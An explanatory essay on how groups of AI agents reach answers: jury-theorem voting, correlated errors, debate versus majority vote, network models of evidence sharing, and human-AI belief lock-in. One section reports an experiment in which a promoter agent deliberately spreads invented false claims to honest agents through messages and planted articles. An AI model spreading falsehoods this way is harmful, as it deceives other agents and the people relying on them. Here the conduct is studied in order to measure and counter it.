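If 101 agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The effect reverses when each agent is wrong more often than right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time with five agents and about 2% of the time with 101. Voting strengthens whatever answer the group already leans towards, so it can't correct a false belief that most members hold.

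When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without the support of half the agents. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that it almost certainly wins if enough agents vote and each is more likely to give it than any other answer.

These results require independent errors, but copies of one model have the same weights, and different models learn from much of the same text. Suppose the five agents all repeat the same answer half the time, because they learned it from one source, and answer independently the rest of the time. Each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right only 64% of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, measure the loss with an effective number of voters,

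N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. In this example ρ is 0.5, so the five agents are worth 1.7 independent ones. Even a million agents would be worth only two.

Using different models reduces the correlation without removing it. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) recorded debates among three different language models on six sets of questions. When the models disagreed, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. A small classifier learned from the debate records when to overrule the majority, and 81% of its reversals were correct. A language model judge did more harm than good when it overruled majorities. The records therefore contain clues about which model is right that a vote ignores, but not every method uses them well.

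### Debate and the martingale theorem

In a typical debate, each agent first answers alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, answers again, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The agents vote at the end.

Debate between models is usually more accurate than a single model answering once. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), one exchange of feedback between two models improved their accuracy in 19 of 21 settings. But a model may also improve by reconsidering its answer alone. Compared with models that did this, the debaters did better in only 9 of 21 settings, or 20 when a larger model was added as judge. Because there were only two debaters, the results can't be compared with a majority vote.

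Choi and colleagues made that comparison with five copies of the same model on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medical exams. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

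Debate beat voting on some sets. On the medical questions, Qwen scored 79% by voting and 81% after two rounds of debate. On arithmetic, however, accuracy was 99% with voting and 67% after five rounds of debate, so the debate must have turned many correct majorities into wrong ones. With a larger Qwen model, debate never beat voting on either of the two sets tested.

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of debate. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. After reading the others, it adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave it. Let S be the agent's total count, p its belief in the right answer, n the number of answers it reads, and p̄ the average belief of the agents that gave them. Its expected belief after the round is

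(S × p + n × p̄) / (S + n).

If p̄ equals p, the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that debate on average leaves it at p. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another's answers.

For example, suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, which is a 60% belief in the right answer. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds them to its counts. On average three are right and two are wrong, so the counts become 6 and 4 and the belief stays at 60%. If four answers are right, the belief rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%.

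Debate makes the final vote slightly worse, because all five agents have moved in the same direction and their answers are no longer independent. An immediate vote would be right 68% of the time, compared with 67% after one round of debate and 66% after two.

In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But the model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. If agents could tell a sound argument from a bad one, the prediction of flat accuracy would no longer follow.

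To see how much this could help, Choi and colleagues made agents keep any right answer once they had given it, a rule that can only be applied if the answers are already known. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. When agents instead gave extra weight to the previous round's majority, they reached about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly below a plain vote.

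### How debate can favour the truth

Two replies from 2026 each drop an assumption of the martingale theorem, and other work uses a different model of debate.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, weight each answer by the agent's stated confidence. They prove that belief in the truth rises on average if higher confidence goes with correctness. Suppose an agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, a 60% belief in the right answer. It then sees three right answers, each with a weight of 2, and two wrong ones, each with a weight of 1. The counts become 9 and 4, and its belief rises to 69%. If the weights were reversed, its belief would fall to 50%.

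Language models are often confident when wrong, so researchers trained two small models to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence of other models. They also generated ten answers and started each debate with the five that differed most from one another, instead of with five random answers. As a result, the chance that at least one starting answer was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

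Starting from a diverse set of answers discards evidence about which answer is most common. If six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways, the selection keeps one right answer and four wrong ones. Agents that only count answers would then do worse. The proof that diversity helps assumes that more distinct answers never reduce the chance of success, which is plausible only if the agents can recognise the right answer.

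With both changes, debate beat voting on all eight tests for both models, by about 2.5 percentage points on average. That comparison favours debate, because the voters hadn't received the extra training. A fairer comparison is with models trained to pick the best answer without stating their confidence. Stating confidence helped in 15 of 16 such comparisons, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

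In Liu and colleagues' model, an agent learns from its own critique of what it has read as well as from the number of agents behind each answer. Suppose the critique gives the agent in the earlier example 2 more counts per round and assigns 80% of them to the right answer. The agent's expected belief rises from 60% to 63% in the first round and to 65% in the second. The gains shrink because the critique adds the same number of counts to a growing total. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, so the vote helps less. Debate can therefore help at first and do harm later.

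Reinforcement learning can train AI agents to critique each other's answers. In one experiment, a model solved a maths problem several times, then read two of its own solutions and gave a final answer, and a verifier marked both stages. Before this training, one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3 8B lowered average accuracy on four maths tests by 0.6 points compared with voting. Afterwards, debate raised it by 4.9 points, from 56.7% to 61.6%. The verifier supplied outside information during training, and the agents used what they had learned from it in debates without a verifier.

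Hu and colleagues proved a competing theorem in 2025, that debate can beat voting even without such changes. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes this result. In the theorem, agents treat each response as evidence of varying strength. The responses must be independent given the underlying truth, and at least one of them must fit the truth better than any rival.

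Suppose four agents give weak arguments for a false claim, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A fifth gives a proof that is 100 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 100 to 2⁴, or about 6 to 1 against the claim, even though four of the five agents support it. The two theorems are compatible because one describes agents that count answers and the other agents that weigh them. Which one applies depends on whether the agents can recognise a good argument.

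Yoa and colleagues suggest using debate only when it is likely to help. In their system, a lead agent answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if it seems unsure, judging by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. On 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way, 86.4% with a vote of seven and 74.8% with ordinary debate. The system solved only four more problems than voting did, but it used about a fifth as much text.

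The money spent on debate could instead buy more independent answers to vote on. *PACE* (2026) reports a test in which three rounds of debate among five agents used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. It also gives an approximate formula for how much debate must improve the agents' accuracy to justify the extra tokens. On yes-or-no questions, agents that start at 60% accuracy would have to reach about 70% if their final answers were still independent, and 80% if the correlation between those answers were 0.5.

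### Communities that gather evidence

Agents can also run their own tests and share the results. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced a model of this in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to scientists. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (Michalski, Serwata and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which doctors choose between an old treatment known to work half the time and a new one that may be better or worse.

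Suppose the new treatment works in either 60% or 40% of cases. In each round, doctors who think it is probably better give it to ten patients and share the results with the doctors they are connected to. The others use the old treatment and learn nothing new. If the new treatment succeeds k times in n trials, everyone who sees the results multiplies the odds that it is better by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(2k − n).

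Suppose a new treatment really is better, and five doctors each start out 60% confident that it is. A doctor who works alone and sees four successes in ten patients becomes only 40% confident and gives up on the treatment. The chance of a result at least this bad is 17%. If the doctors pool their results, each has results from 50 patients, and the chance that the evidence makes them give up falls to 6%.

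Doctors who pool their results all give up together, so nobody is left to produce the evidence that would change their minds. A single greedy learner can get stuck in the same way. If the five doctors work alone, the chance that they all give up after the first round is about 1 in 8,000. Those who continue can later persuade the rest, provided there is some connection between them.

Zollman found in simulations that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the truth, a pattern now known as the Zollman effect. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues showed that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, with a small difference between the options, few trials per round and few agents. In the example, if each doctor treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that pooled results would make everyone give up in the first round would be less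 than 1 in 100,000. More communication would then speed up learning with almost no risk.

Pressure to conform is another risk. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models agents who are rewarded for acting like their neighbours and penalised for acting differently. Suppose a doctor expects the new treatment to work 60% of the time and the old one 50%, but both of her neighbours use the old one. If each match adds 0.03 to an option's value and each mismatch subtracts 0.03, the old treatment scores 0.56 and the new one 0.54. She uses the old treatment even though she correctly believes the new one is better, and her neighbours lose the evidence she would have produced. In the paper's simulations, conformity generally made groups less likely to agree on the truth and could split them permanently. It can help when agents start with good, independent information,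 because following the majority then combines that information, as voting does.

What agents share also matters. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated the old dispute over whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston or takes up oxygen. Half of the agents measured how much gas a burning material absorbed, and the other half measured the change in its mass. In this simplified version, both theories predicted the same gas uptake, so only the mass measurements could distinguish them.

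When agents shared only what each theory predicted, those who measured mass came to favour the oxygen theory and those who measured gas came to favour the phlogiston theory. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen, because the agents who measured mass had decisive evidence that the others lacked. If all the agents had only repeated what they had heard, sharing their support could have spread a mistake.

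### How one false claim spreads

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, used 540 invented claims to study false beliefs in groups of AI agents. They compare false beliefs shared among agents to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. In each trial, one agent promoted a false claim to five honest ones. The agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small simulated web. The promoter published a supporting article every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

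The models accepted at most 9% of the claims when Yu and colleagues asked them directly, without any of this material. After ten rounds in the network, average acceptance ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94% for Qwen3 32B, with Claude Opus 5 at 40% and GPT-5.5 at 50%. Larger models were not consistently safer, since Qwen3 8B accepted fewer claims (85%) than Qwen3 32B.

Claims were harder to spread in mathematics than in commerce, where new products appear all the time. Among the Qwen models, acceptance was 72% for mathematical claims and 98% for commercial ones. No page in the simulated web mentioned the invented names before the promoter did. An agent that knows nothing about a product can reasonably give some weight to several articles about it, but it is wrong to treat them as independent when one promoter wrote them or persuaded their authors.

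The false beliefs also outlasted their source. When the promoter stopped halfway through, acceptance over the next five rounds changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, because the articles and the agents' notes remained. Honest agents' articles weren't essential to the spread, since acceptance stayed high even when the rules prevented them from publishing. In a test of remedies, the final rates were:

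| Remedy | Honest agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels on official sources | 83.4% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim, added after it had spread | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent after it had spread | 27.8% |

General warnings did little because they gave the agents no information about the claim itself. The direct correction worked best, but it came from someone who already knew the truth. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents could have found the mistake themselves if they had been able to check, for example by trying to buy the product.

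### When people and models learn from each other

People can be part of the same loop when models learn beliefs from them and they in turn learn from the models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop can lock a whole population into a false belief if people and models trust each other too much.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person takes new measurements forever and also listens to the AI, which forms its estimate from everyone's reports. The people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's report, relative to the confidence the person states, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group converges on the truth if

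(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and settles on a false value if the product is greater than 1.

The product is how much of a measurement's weight returns after one trip from the people to the AI and back. At 0.9, the repeated weights shrink and add up to at most ten times the original, so the group is overconfident, but new measurements still correct it. At 1.1, the weight of an early error grows by 10% on each trip, reaching about 117 times the original after 50 trips, and new measurements arrive too slowly to correct it. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 in both directions are enough to push the product above 1, though people may trust a source less when it summarises a larger crowd.

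The condition of excess trust can hold even when everyone is honest and reasons carefully about each message. The error is counting the same evidence again each time it comes back. People who knew how the AI had formed its estimate could discount the part that came from them. Information from outside the loop, such as fact-checking, also works against lock-in, but the model leaves out most such sources.

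Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on one of four questions from ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model summarised all the agents' opinions, and the agents revised their own after reading the summary. On all four questions, the agents converged on a view near one extreme. However, the questions were matters of opinion and the agents had no new evidence, so the simulation shows how diversity of opinion can disappear, but doesn't show that a group would ignore facts that contradict its view.

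For evidence from real use, the study analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. If models and users reinforce each other's ideas, the range of ideas in users' messages should narrow, especially after a new version trained on more recent human text replaces an old one. On the study's main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend in this range turned downward at all three version changes it could examine.

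Other results were mixed. Diversity on that measure fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed frequent users individually, all six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers don't know what caused the declines, and something else may have changed at the same time as the versions. A narrower range of topics also doesn't mean that users' beliefs became less accurate. The logs are therefore weak evidence for the feedback loop and don't show lock-in to a false belief.

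### What another agent must add

The value of another agent's answer depends on what the group already knows. If the agent gives answer A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim H by

P(A | H, earlier answers) / P(A | not H, earlier answers).

If an agent would repeat the majority's answer whether or not it was true, its agreement is not evidence for that answer (the likelihood ratio is 1). The agent can help only if it has new evidence, better judgment, or errors that are independent of the other agents' errors.

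An agent that looks up a museum's current opening hours brings new evidence. It helps most if it shares the source as well as what it found, so that others don't count the same page twice. An agent with different training may not share the group's mistake, provided it answers before reading the others' answers. An agent with better judgment can find the flaw in an argument that everyone else accepted, even without new facts. It may change the result through debate, but only if the others can recognise that it is right.
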